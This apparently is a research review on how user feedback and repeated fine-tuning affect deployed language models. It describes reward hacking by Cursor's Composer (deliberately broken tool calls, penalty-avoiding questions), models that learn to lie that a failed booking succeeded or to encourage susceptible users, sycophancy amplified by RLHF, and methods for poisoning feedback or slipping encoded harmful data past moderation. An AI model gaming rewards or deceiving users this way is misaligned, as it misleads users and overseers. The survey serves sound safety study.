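On-policy training may be more useful for teaching refusals than for protecting them by itself. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a method in which a model responds to a prompt, then scores its own response while shown a contrasting prompt. This reduced flattery and undue agreement from 15.4% to 8.1%, while a supervised version reached 11.2%. The on-policy models resisted about 99% of attempts to bypass their refusals, compared with 87% for the supervised models. They also largely avoided side effects such as a 28-point drop on a maths test.

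*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a similar method reduced both harmful replies and over-refusal. That is encouraging, because replaying supplied refusals usually reduces one but increases the other. But both papers concern safety training itself, and neither shows how long the refusals would last through a stream of later updates.

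### Repeated jobs on fine-tuning services

OpenAI and Microsoft accept already fine-tuned models for further training, so a customer could reproduce something like the six-order experiment by running three ordinary fine-tuning jobs, without meaning any harm.

Screening the uploaded examples can't prevent this loss, because they contain nothing harmful. Screening can also miss deliberate attacks. Halawi and colleagues (2024), cited by Alssum and colleagues, encoded harmful examples to get them past moderation filters.

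A test of the finished model, like OpenAI's check in 13 safety categories, can catch the loss whatever caused it. If a model goes through several training jobs, the test's limit on harmful compliance can be fixed or relative to the previous version, and the choice affects which jobs pass. When Llama was trained on German, then code, then science, its harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 28.7%, then 30.4%, then 52.1%. A rule that allowed each job to add up to 25 points would have passed all three, while a fixed ceiling of 25% would have stopped the first.

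Capping the number of jobs would be a poor substitute for such a test. Llama was at 30.4% after one job on code and at 19.6% after three jobs on science, German and code.

The provider also runs the training, so it can mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. Alssum and colleagues studied this arrangement, and their results suggest that it would work well if the original model already refuses reliably. The provider would also need to test for over-refusal, because Mistral trained with supplied refusals would pass a test of harmful compliance almost perfectly, and customers would then be the ones to discover the over-refusal.

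## When ordinary feedback leans in one direction

Users can bias a model without meaning to. They may rate replies honestly but, on the whole, slightly prefer agreement to correction, short answers to complete ones, or a smooth conversation to an awkward question. Individual quirks cancel out over millions of ratings, but a shared preference remains, so more ratings only make training copy it more exactly.

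### Why more ratings don't remove a shared preference

Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt, and the model agrees in 20% of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. When users compare one reply of each kind, 55% prefer the one that agrees. A developer could easily miss that preference in 100 comparisons, but not in a million.

A standard reward model turns this split into a difference in reward by taking the logarithm of the odds:

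$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

Suppose replies differ only in whether they agree with the user, and agreement earns $\Delta r$ more reward. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With $\Delta r = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is 7.4, which raises agreement from 20% of replies to 65%. If the developer uses this model as the new reference and trains again on the same preferences, agreement reaches 93%, although barely more than half of users preferred agreement.

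Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general form of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the effect doesn't depend on having too few ratings.

The effect is small when the model hardly ever agrees at the start. If it agrees in 0.1% of replies, the first round of training in the example raises that only to 0.7%. A few strong objections can also outweigh many mild preferences for flattery. If the agreeing reply wins 60% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where agreement is dangerous, the average log-odds are slightly negative, at about −0.09, and gentle training makes the model less agreeable.

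To see how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts that contained a false belief, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. Optimising for human preferences therefore favoured the truth on most of these prompts.

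Product ratings may be more biased, because a person who rates the answer to their own question often shares the mistake in it, whereas an outside rater may not. Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, but they didn't test this conjecture.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

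The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that look harmless can do this by adding up. Suppose the original rewards favour a frank reply over a flattering one by 0.14, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.05. Any one change leaves frankness ahead by 0.09, and any two leave it ahead by 0.04. With all three, flattery leads by 0.01, so training pushes the model towards flattery. A developer who tests the changes one at a time would find that the model still tends to be frank.

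Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts, found no problems, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to different groups of users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite this, OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision.

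The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, the same signal that OpenAI had just added to the rewards. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, both the training and the test will count it as an improvement.

OpenAI writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this "likely" amplified the shift, but it doesn't claim that the thumbs ratings caused the problem by themselves. It also defends the ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It reports cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but no evidence of a broad effect. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said more bluntly that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

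The trouble seems to have started earlier. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises New York Times reporting that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success. By March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman was receiving emails about conversations in which users felt uniquely understood, and in some of these the chatbot had validated delusions. The April update can't explain these earlier conversations. The case is good evidence that a company can release a sycophantic model with good user ratings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on those ratings.

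### How Cursor's coding agent learned to avoid penalties

Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours, which gives user feedback much more influence than an occasional update does. Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are modest, but a product that can be updated several times a day could accumulate many of them.

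The same training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began to issue broken ones on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken command scores nothing because the example never reaches training. Training therefore makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, and some of the lost probability shifts to broken commands. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. In this example, they would then score −1, which is lower than the average for an attempt with even a small chance of success.

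Composer also started avoiding penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of editing on risky tasks. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some of the questions were useful because the request was vague. But because of a quirk in the reward rule, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the rule.

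Doing less can be an improvement, as it was for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back suggestions that programmers would probably reject. Jackson and colleagues report that the retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before while seeing a fifth fewer. But Composer's falling edit rate alone couldn't show whether the model was asking sensible questions or avoiding work.

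#### Do real users expose such tricks?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live use offers more opportunities for *reward hacking*, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, but they argue that real users also make it harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas a programmer who needs working code will object, and that objection serves as a bug report.

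This argument has some merit, especially for code, because a programmer can run the program and bad edits tend to disappear from the codebase. Simulated training has the problem too. Cursor found unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5 after it greatly increased the number of artificial tasks, even though automated tests scored the results.

The two evasions support the argument less than they seem to. Staff found the needless questions by watching the edit rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the broken commands. They don't report in either case that user ratings fell and training then corrected the model. They also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but the dispute is about whether the reward does capture what users want.

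A fall in complaints can also mislead if users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two writing assistants. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine emails, but the better one writes excellent drafts more often. It also succeeds with 70% of difficult emails, compared with 30% for the other. Users who get an excellent draft try something difficult next, while those who get an adequate one send another routine request. Over two rounds, the better assistant succeeds 81% of the time and the worse one 87%, so an A/B test would favor the worse one. The numbers are invented, but the same effect lets a model improve its score by steering users towards easy requests.

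### What Meta found when it trained on reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested the effect of user approval more directly. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

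| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test. The 9.7% gain is barely statistically significant, with a range of about 1% to 19%, but the 28% gain is clear. The models became more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

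Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that gave hearts the most weight therefore sometimes said goodbye again and again to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Predicting users' reactions more accurately wouldn't have solved this, because the reward model already predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier models, its average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But hearts were an imperfect measure of a good reply. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering such examples out of the training data had little effect, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead.

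*CharacterFlywheel*, a later Meta project, was more cautious with these signals. It found that users often give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when flattery and good wishes are common. It judged predictions of user behaviour unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose example replies. Its main reward came from trained annotators.

Even so, version 12 of its chat model went wrong. The reward model scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In the live test, a measure of chatbot use fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

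Version 12 also used far too many emojis. In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so they couldn't affect the reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. In a live product, the model wrote many of those turns, so a habit can reinforce itself even after the developer stops rewarding it.

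### When only a few users reward harmful replies

Feedback can lean in different directions for different users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated ratings over several rounds of KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, simulated users told the model about a temptation, such as using drugs. Some rewarded encouragement, while others rewarded sound advice. The model saw a short description of each user that hinted at which kind they were.

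When only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention that the users were gullible. Averages can hide this. If the model gives harmful advice to every susceptible user and nobody else, the overall rate of harmful advice is only 2%.

In another setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so training taught the model to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking at all, which was harder to detect.

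Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem before. When 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

These results show what training can do if some users reward harm, but they don't measure how many real users do. The researchers defined the simulated users' preferences themselves and acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. The models were also small by current standards, although the larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

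A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), reworked three of the settings. It points out that two of the original settings couldn't test targeting, because they contained only susceptible users and gave the model no clear hint about who was susceptible. The follow-up added users who didn't reward harm and made the hints clearer. Whether safety training increased or reduced harmful behaviour depended on the design of the setting. The original results may therefore not apply generally, and a safer starting model may not always resist this kind of feedback.

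### Whether fast feedback corrects itself

Jackson and colleagues hold that quick feedback exposes faults, and the CharacterFlywheel team calls its own process "self-correcting". Evidence supports both claims. False refusals on Meta's user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% across 15 versions, despite some increases along the way. The GPT-4o update lasted only a few days after reaching all users. A company that updates once a year would leave users with a bad model for much longer.

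In these cases, though, people did much of the correcting. Meta's staff tracked a dozen measures and changed the annotators' guidelines after the emoji problem. OpenAI's staff withdrew the update. Without that intervention, further training on thumbs ratings might have made GPT-4o more sycophantic, since users in the A/B test had seemed to like the updated model.

The opposing view is that feedback rewards whatever users can't recognise as bad. Williams and colleagues demonstrate this in simulation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from real users. They used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. These conversations received a higher share of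 thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had actually happened, and users gave lower ratings mainly when they noticed the harm. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average. Those in which users had acted on the assistant's words or judgements against their own values scored well below average and often contained expressions of regret.

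The study can't show that the harmful content caused the good ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Users' preferences also don't always carry over to the model. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among replies to 360 artificial prompts, stronger selection did not much change the rate of harmful replies. That preference model had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the preference in the raw ratings.

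Better experiments could separate the two views. A developer could show some users the information they normally lack, such as a failed booking or the result of running the code, before they rate a reply. If their ratings hardly change, users were already judging well, but if the ratings drop, ordinary feedback has been rewarding replies with flaws users couldn't see. Asking the same users to rate the replies again a month later would test for harm that takes time to appear.

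It would also help to record what happens when a new evasion appears. If user ratings fall and the next few updates remove the evasion before any employee steps in, the feedback is self-correcting. If ratings hold steady or rise until an employee spots the problem in another measure, it isn't. Developers would have to make these comparisons separately for different groups of users, or they could miss a fault that affects 2% of people. They would also have to test a fixed set of requests alongside live ones, or they could mistake users learning to ask for less for an improvement in the model.

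## The influence of early users

A product's first users can influence a model for a long time if their corrections make it harder to change, or if those corrections affect what later users see and complain about. With a constant step of 0.1, the first of 1,000 corrections ends up with a negligible weight of about $2 \times 10^{-47}$. But this calculation assumes that the model responds to the thousandth correction as readily as to the first, and that the thousandth user would have sent the same correction whatever the model had learned before.

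### When early training makes a model harder to change

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After it collected 100 data points, they updated it 100,000 times on those, then resumed normal training. The program still hadn't recovered after almost a million more data points. They call this *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early experiences, which damages later learning.

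Nobody would train a real system that way, but a program that made nine updates per step of experience also failed. A fresh network learned quickly from that program's stored data, so the data were good enough, and the trained network had become unable to learn from them.

A milder version appears when developers update an existing model instead of training a new one, which is called a *warm start*. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image-recognition network on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It reached 51.7% accuracy on new images, while a network trained on everything from the start reached 56.2%. Even a few passes through the first half lowered the final accuracy somewhat. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, lost little accuracy, reaching 39.6% with a warm start and 40.5% without. Its loss has no separate local minima where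 training can get stuck, and neither does the loss in the one-number model behind the puzzle, which may be why early corrections fade so completely in that model.

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn, an effect called *loss of plasticity*. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave networks a long series of equally hard tasks, each to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. All the earlier training contributes to this loss, not the first task in particular, but the last users to give corrections still have the least effect.

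Early users may influence a model without getting what they asked for. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image networks first on random labels and then mainly on correct ones. The networks forgot most of the random labels but were still less accurate than networks that had started with correct labels. The difference almost vanished in sufficiently large networks.

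### Evidence from language models

Loss of plasticity does occur in language models, but slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually got slower at it, though the changes were small and larger models held out longer. Their fitted formula puts the onset for a model with $P$ parameters at

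$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. For a billion parameters, that is about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

A product that trained on ten million corrections a year, each 500 tokens long, would get through five billion tokens, or one block, a year. So if a released model has lost plasticity, the more likely cause is pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make models harder to adapt. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) links models' tendency to return to earlier behaviour with the amount of data behind that behaviour. This tendency also favours the pretraining text over corrections from all users, early or late.

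Harwani and Zheng also looked for primacy bias in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Some models trained only on English for the first half of training, while others trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All then trained on a mixture that was three-quarters English, after which the English-first models predicted English better. But English made up 87.5% of their total training data, compared with 37.5% for the others, so their advantage could come from seeing English first, seeing more of it, or both.

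The number of passes through early data may matter more than the data's position in the stream. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on maths examples and then switched to reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model scored about the same on a maths test after two passes (15.2%) as after 32 (15.8%). But after 32 passes its next-token predictions were far more confident, and reinforcement learning then improved it much less. A developer who trains repeatedly on a small first batch of corrections could run into the same problem.

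*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a product that learns from its users. The researchers put a 410-million-parameter model through four rounds of feedback, using a larger model in place of human raters. In each round they collected ratings of the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised against it. When every round continued from the previous round's model, early training went too far, and the model earned high predicted rewards for answers that the larger model rated poorly. Two more rounds of fresh ratings didn't fix this. When every round restarted from the original model, the results improved with each round.

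This is decent evidence that an early mistake can outlast later corrections, although the model was small and the penalty for moving away was very weak. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the model's answers becoming less varied. Less varied answers also give raters less to choose between, which makes the model's training data worse.

### How early feedback shapes later feedback

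A *Pólya urn* starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Red could stand for detailed replies and blue for short ones, with every approved reply making its style more common.

The chance of drawing red twice is $\frac12 \times \frac23 = \frac13$. The chance of drawing blue twice is also $\frac13$, which leaves $\frac13$ for one of each. After $n$ draws, every number of reds from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains that the share of red settles down in any single run, but chance alone determines where, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

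The early draws largely determine the final share of red balls. If the first ball is red, red ends up in the majority three times out of four. The first $n$ draws account for $n/(n+2)$ of the variance in the final share, which is 83% after ten draws and 98% after a hundred.

The urn doesn't quite solve the puzzle, because its steps shrink as balls are added. The thousandth new ball is only one of 1,002. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, studied a version that allows constant steps. To apply it to replies, let $X$ be the share that are detailed. If a user approves a detailed reply, $X$ moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to 1, and if a user approves a short one, it moves the same fraction of the way to 0. If the user doesn't approve the reply, $X$ stays the same.

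With constant steps, $X$ always ends up at 0 or 1, even if users like both styles equally. In that case, each approval reduces the expected value of $X(1-X)$, which measures how undecided the outcome still is:

$$\mathbb{E}[X'(1-X')] = (1-\gamma^2)\,X(1-X)$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the first 69 approvals remove half of the uncertainty and the first 300 remove about 95%. After that, the model nearly always writes in one style. Recent approvals still carry the most weight, but almost all of them are for the style that early users happened to favour, because later users rarely see the other one.

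The model can settle on the style that users like less. Suppose users approve 60% of detailed replies and 50% of short ones, and the model starts with equal shares of each and uses steps of 0.1. In roughly one run out of seven, it ends up writing only short replies. Lamberton and colleagues proved that constant steps always carry some risk of this, but steps of $1/(n+1)$ eliminate it. With smaller steps, more ratings of both styles accumulate before the model settles on one.

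Real products have ways to escape lock-in that this model lacks. A thumbs-down counts against the current style, and a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model keeps the other style from disappearing. Users can also ask for more detail from a model that never offers it. Thumbs-up ratings are the most vulnerable to lock-in because users can give them only to replies they have seen.

### Early votes and recommendations

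People create another feedback loop when they can see each other's ratings. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, starting some with an extra up-vote and others with an extra down-vote. Random assignment matters because a comment with good early ratings may just be a good comment.

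In Taylor's 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias, an early up-vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. An early down-vote had no lasting effect overall, because some people followed it while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. An early rating can therefore have a lasting effect, but people may also counter one they think is unfair. Chatbot users don't normally see how others rated a reply, so the 25% figure doesn't apply to them.

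Recommender systems are a closer match, because they choose what users see and then learn from the clicks. Chaney and colleagues simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). The simulated users became more alike than their tastes warranted, with no benefit to them. *T-RECS* (2021) describes isolating the loop's effect by comparing a recommender trained only once, after 50 startup steps, with one that keeps being retrained.

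Later simulations disagree about how feedback loops affect individual users, and the effect evidently depends on the details of the simulation. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), each person bought a wider variety of items, while overall demand concentrated on a few popular ones. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) kept the rate at which people accept recommendations constant and found that each person's variety shrank over time. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) found that in one setting, random recommendations made users more alike than the feedback loop did.

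There is firmer evidence that one system's biases pass to the next through the data. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes a study by Jadidinejad and colleagues that used a randomised dataset for comparison. New recommenders strongly resembled the deployed recommender whose users had supplied their training data. If the deployed recommender favoured popular items, the data did too. Early influence can therefore persist even when a developer replaces the old model with a newly trained one.

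### What is missing for deployed language models

A product's first users can be very different from its later ones. When ChatGPT came out, about 80% of its users had typically masculine names, according to Quartz's report on *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI says that among users whose names it could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. These figures don't show that ChatGPT still reflects the tastes of its first users, or that men and women want different replies.

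No published study appears to have measured how much the early users of a deployed language model influence its later versions. A developer could test this by giving two copies of a model different early users, then assigning later users to the copies at random and checking whether the difference between the copies fades. The closest evidence comes from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that the range of concepts in the conversations narrowed around the release of new model versions. The paper counts this as partial support for a feedback loop between users and models. But a new version changes many things at once, and the analysis doesn't separate early users from late ones.

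### Exploration, resets and reweighting

A developer can keep showing users some replies in the less popular style. If the model picks its style at random for 10% of replies, the worse style appears in at least 5% of them. With approval rates of 60% and 50%, this loses about half an approval per 100 replies, compared with ten if the model settled on the worse style for good. Such exploration does little harm when testing tone or length, but it is unacceptable for safety because a developer can't try out harmful answers to see whether users approve.

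Resets change the model itself. Nikishin and colleagues periodically gave new random weights to the last layers of their networks, or sometimes to the whole network, while keeping the stored data. Typical scores on games and robot tasks rose by 26% to 34%. Performance dipped after each reset, which *AltNet* (2025) treats as a serious drawback because an untrained network then controls the actions. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that plasticity falls most at the start of training, which may be a reason to reset more often then.

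Resetting a language model to random weights would ruin it, so its developer has to reset it towards an earlier version. Liu, Liu and colleagues averaged the overtrained model's weights with those of the base model, then reset the neurons most responsible for its excessive certainty, after which reinforcement learning worked better. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting from the same model every round and training the reward model on all the ratings so far. This method gives up any gains that further training of the latest model might have brought, and training the reward model takes more computation every round. Because the early ratings stay in the data, a reset can restore the model's ability to learn but leave a bias in the data in place.

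Reweighting corrects for differences between the mix of early raters and the eventual mix of users. Suppose 80% of 1,000 early raters belong to one group that will eventually make up 48% of users. The developer can multiply that group's ratings by $0.48/0.80 = 0.6$ and the other group's by $0.52/0.20 = 2.6$. The weighted average then reflects the eventual mix, but it is only as precise as an average from about 610 equally weighted raters. The developer also has to know each rater's group and assume that the underrepresented group's few early members resemble those who will join later. Anyone who falsely claims to belong to that group makes their ratings count more than four times as much.

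## The influence of persistent and coordinated users

Some users try to change a model for everyone else by sending *poisoned* feedback, which is meant to plant a behaviour rather than report a real preference. They don't need access to the developer's computers or training data. They write prompts and rate replies as other users do, but one person may do so hundreds of times, or a group may agree in advance on what to approve. If the developer trains shared weights on this feedback, the change affects everyone who uses the model.

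A poisoned rating can look exactly like an honest one. A thumbs-up for a false claim may come from a saboteur or from someone who believes the claim, so a defence that removes the saboteur's rating will often remove the believer's too.

### Spam filters, Tay and BlenderBot 3

Spam filters had this problem long before chatbots did. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how to ruin SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attack requires no false reports. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, users correctly mark it as spam, and the filter then treats those words as signs of spam.

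In a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, a word that appears in 5 of the spam emails and 50 of the legitimate ones has a basic score of about 0.09. This score is the word's rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and legitimate mail, and a score of 1 means certain spam. If the filter then trains on 101 attack emails that contain the word and are labeled as spam, the score rises to 0.68. The same attack moves the score of a common word, found in 1,000 spam and 2,000 legitimate emails, only from 0.33 to 0.35, because that word already appears in far more of the training emails.

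In one experiment, attack emails that made up 1% of the training set caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

Spammers have also tried to shift Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any of them worked.

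Microsoft's chatbot Tay started talking to people on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It was supposed to learn more about language as it chatted with more people (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Within hours it was repeating offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that the company blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability in the first 24 hours.

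Microsoft didn't explain what the vulnerability was. A chatbot can repeat a user's words without any training, so it isn't clear how much of Tay's behaviour came from learning rather than copying. Tay is good evidence that a coordinated group can quickly embarrass a public chatbot, but we can't infer much from it about how easily users can retrain one.

Meta expected hostile users when it released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot, which ran on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down. Meta planned to train on this feedback in large batches rather than continuously, which left time to examine it first.

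Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed more than 227,000 of the conversations. They classed about 30% of participants as hostile or toxic, using a rough rule based on how many messages a safety filter had flagged. Much of these participants' feedback still seemed genuine. Paid raters judged 91.7% of the replies that ordinary users had liked to be good, compared with 80.9% of those that hostile users had liked. The figure was 76.6% for replies in hostile conversations that received no feedback, so even a hostile user's thumbs-up was slightly informative.

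Removing the least trustworthy users didn't help much. A reward model trained on all the users' ratings judged replies correctly 80.7% of the time. This rose to 82.0% after Xu and colleagues dropped users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions. A reward model trained on paid raters' ratings was right 88.8% of the time, with a quarter as many ratings. Ordinary noise may therefore have done more harm than trolls in this case. The final model, which learned from both kinds of ratings, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%.

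### What a few hundred ratings can plant

A user who can only give thumbs ratings can't submit a false statement directly as training data, because the model writes the replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets around this restriction. The attacker writes prompts that the model sometimes answers falsely, then rates the false replies up and the true ones down. Training on these ratings makes the false reply more likely, and some of the change carries over to other users' ordinary questions about the same subject.

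The attack depends on the model giving the false reply some of the time, but not always. If the model gives it with probability $p$, the attacker can approve it in a share $p$ of the attempts, and training can raise its probability by at most $1-p$. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$ and zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO, which learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses. In the basic experiment, 200 of the 2,000 ratings were poisoned, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. The first goal was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false statement in 5% of two-choice questions before training and in 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attack prompts also contained the question that other users would ask.

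The table shows this result with those for false financial news and for code that skips a security check:

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned ratings | Clean ratings | False or insecure option chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 51–65% |
| False financial news | 200 | 1,800 | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | 53% |

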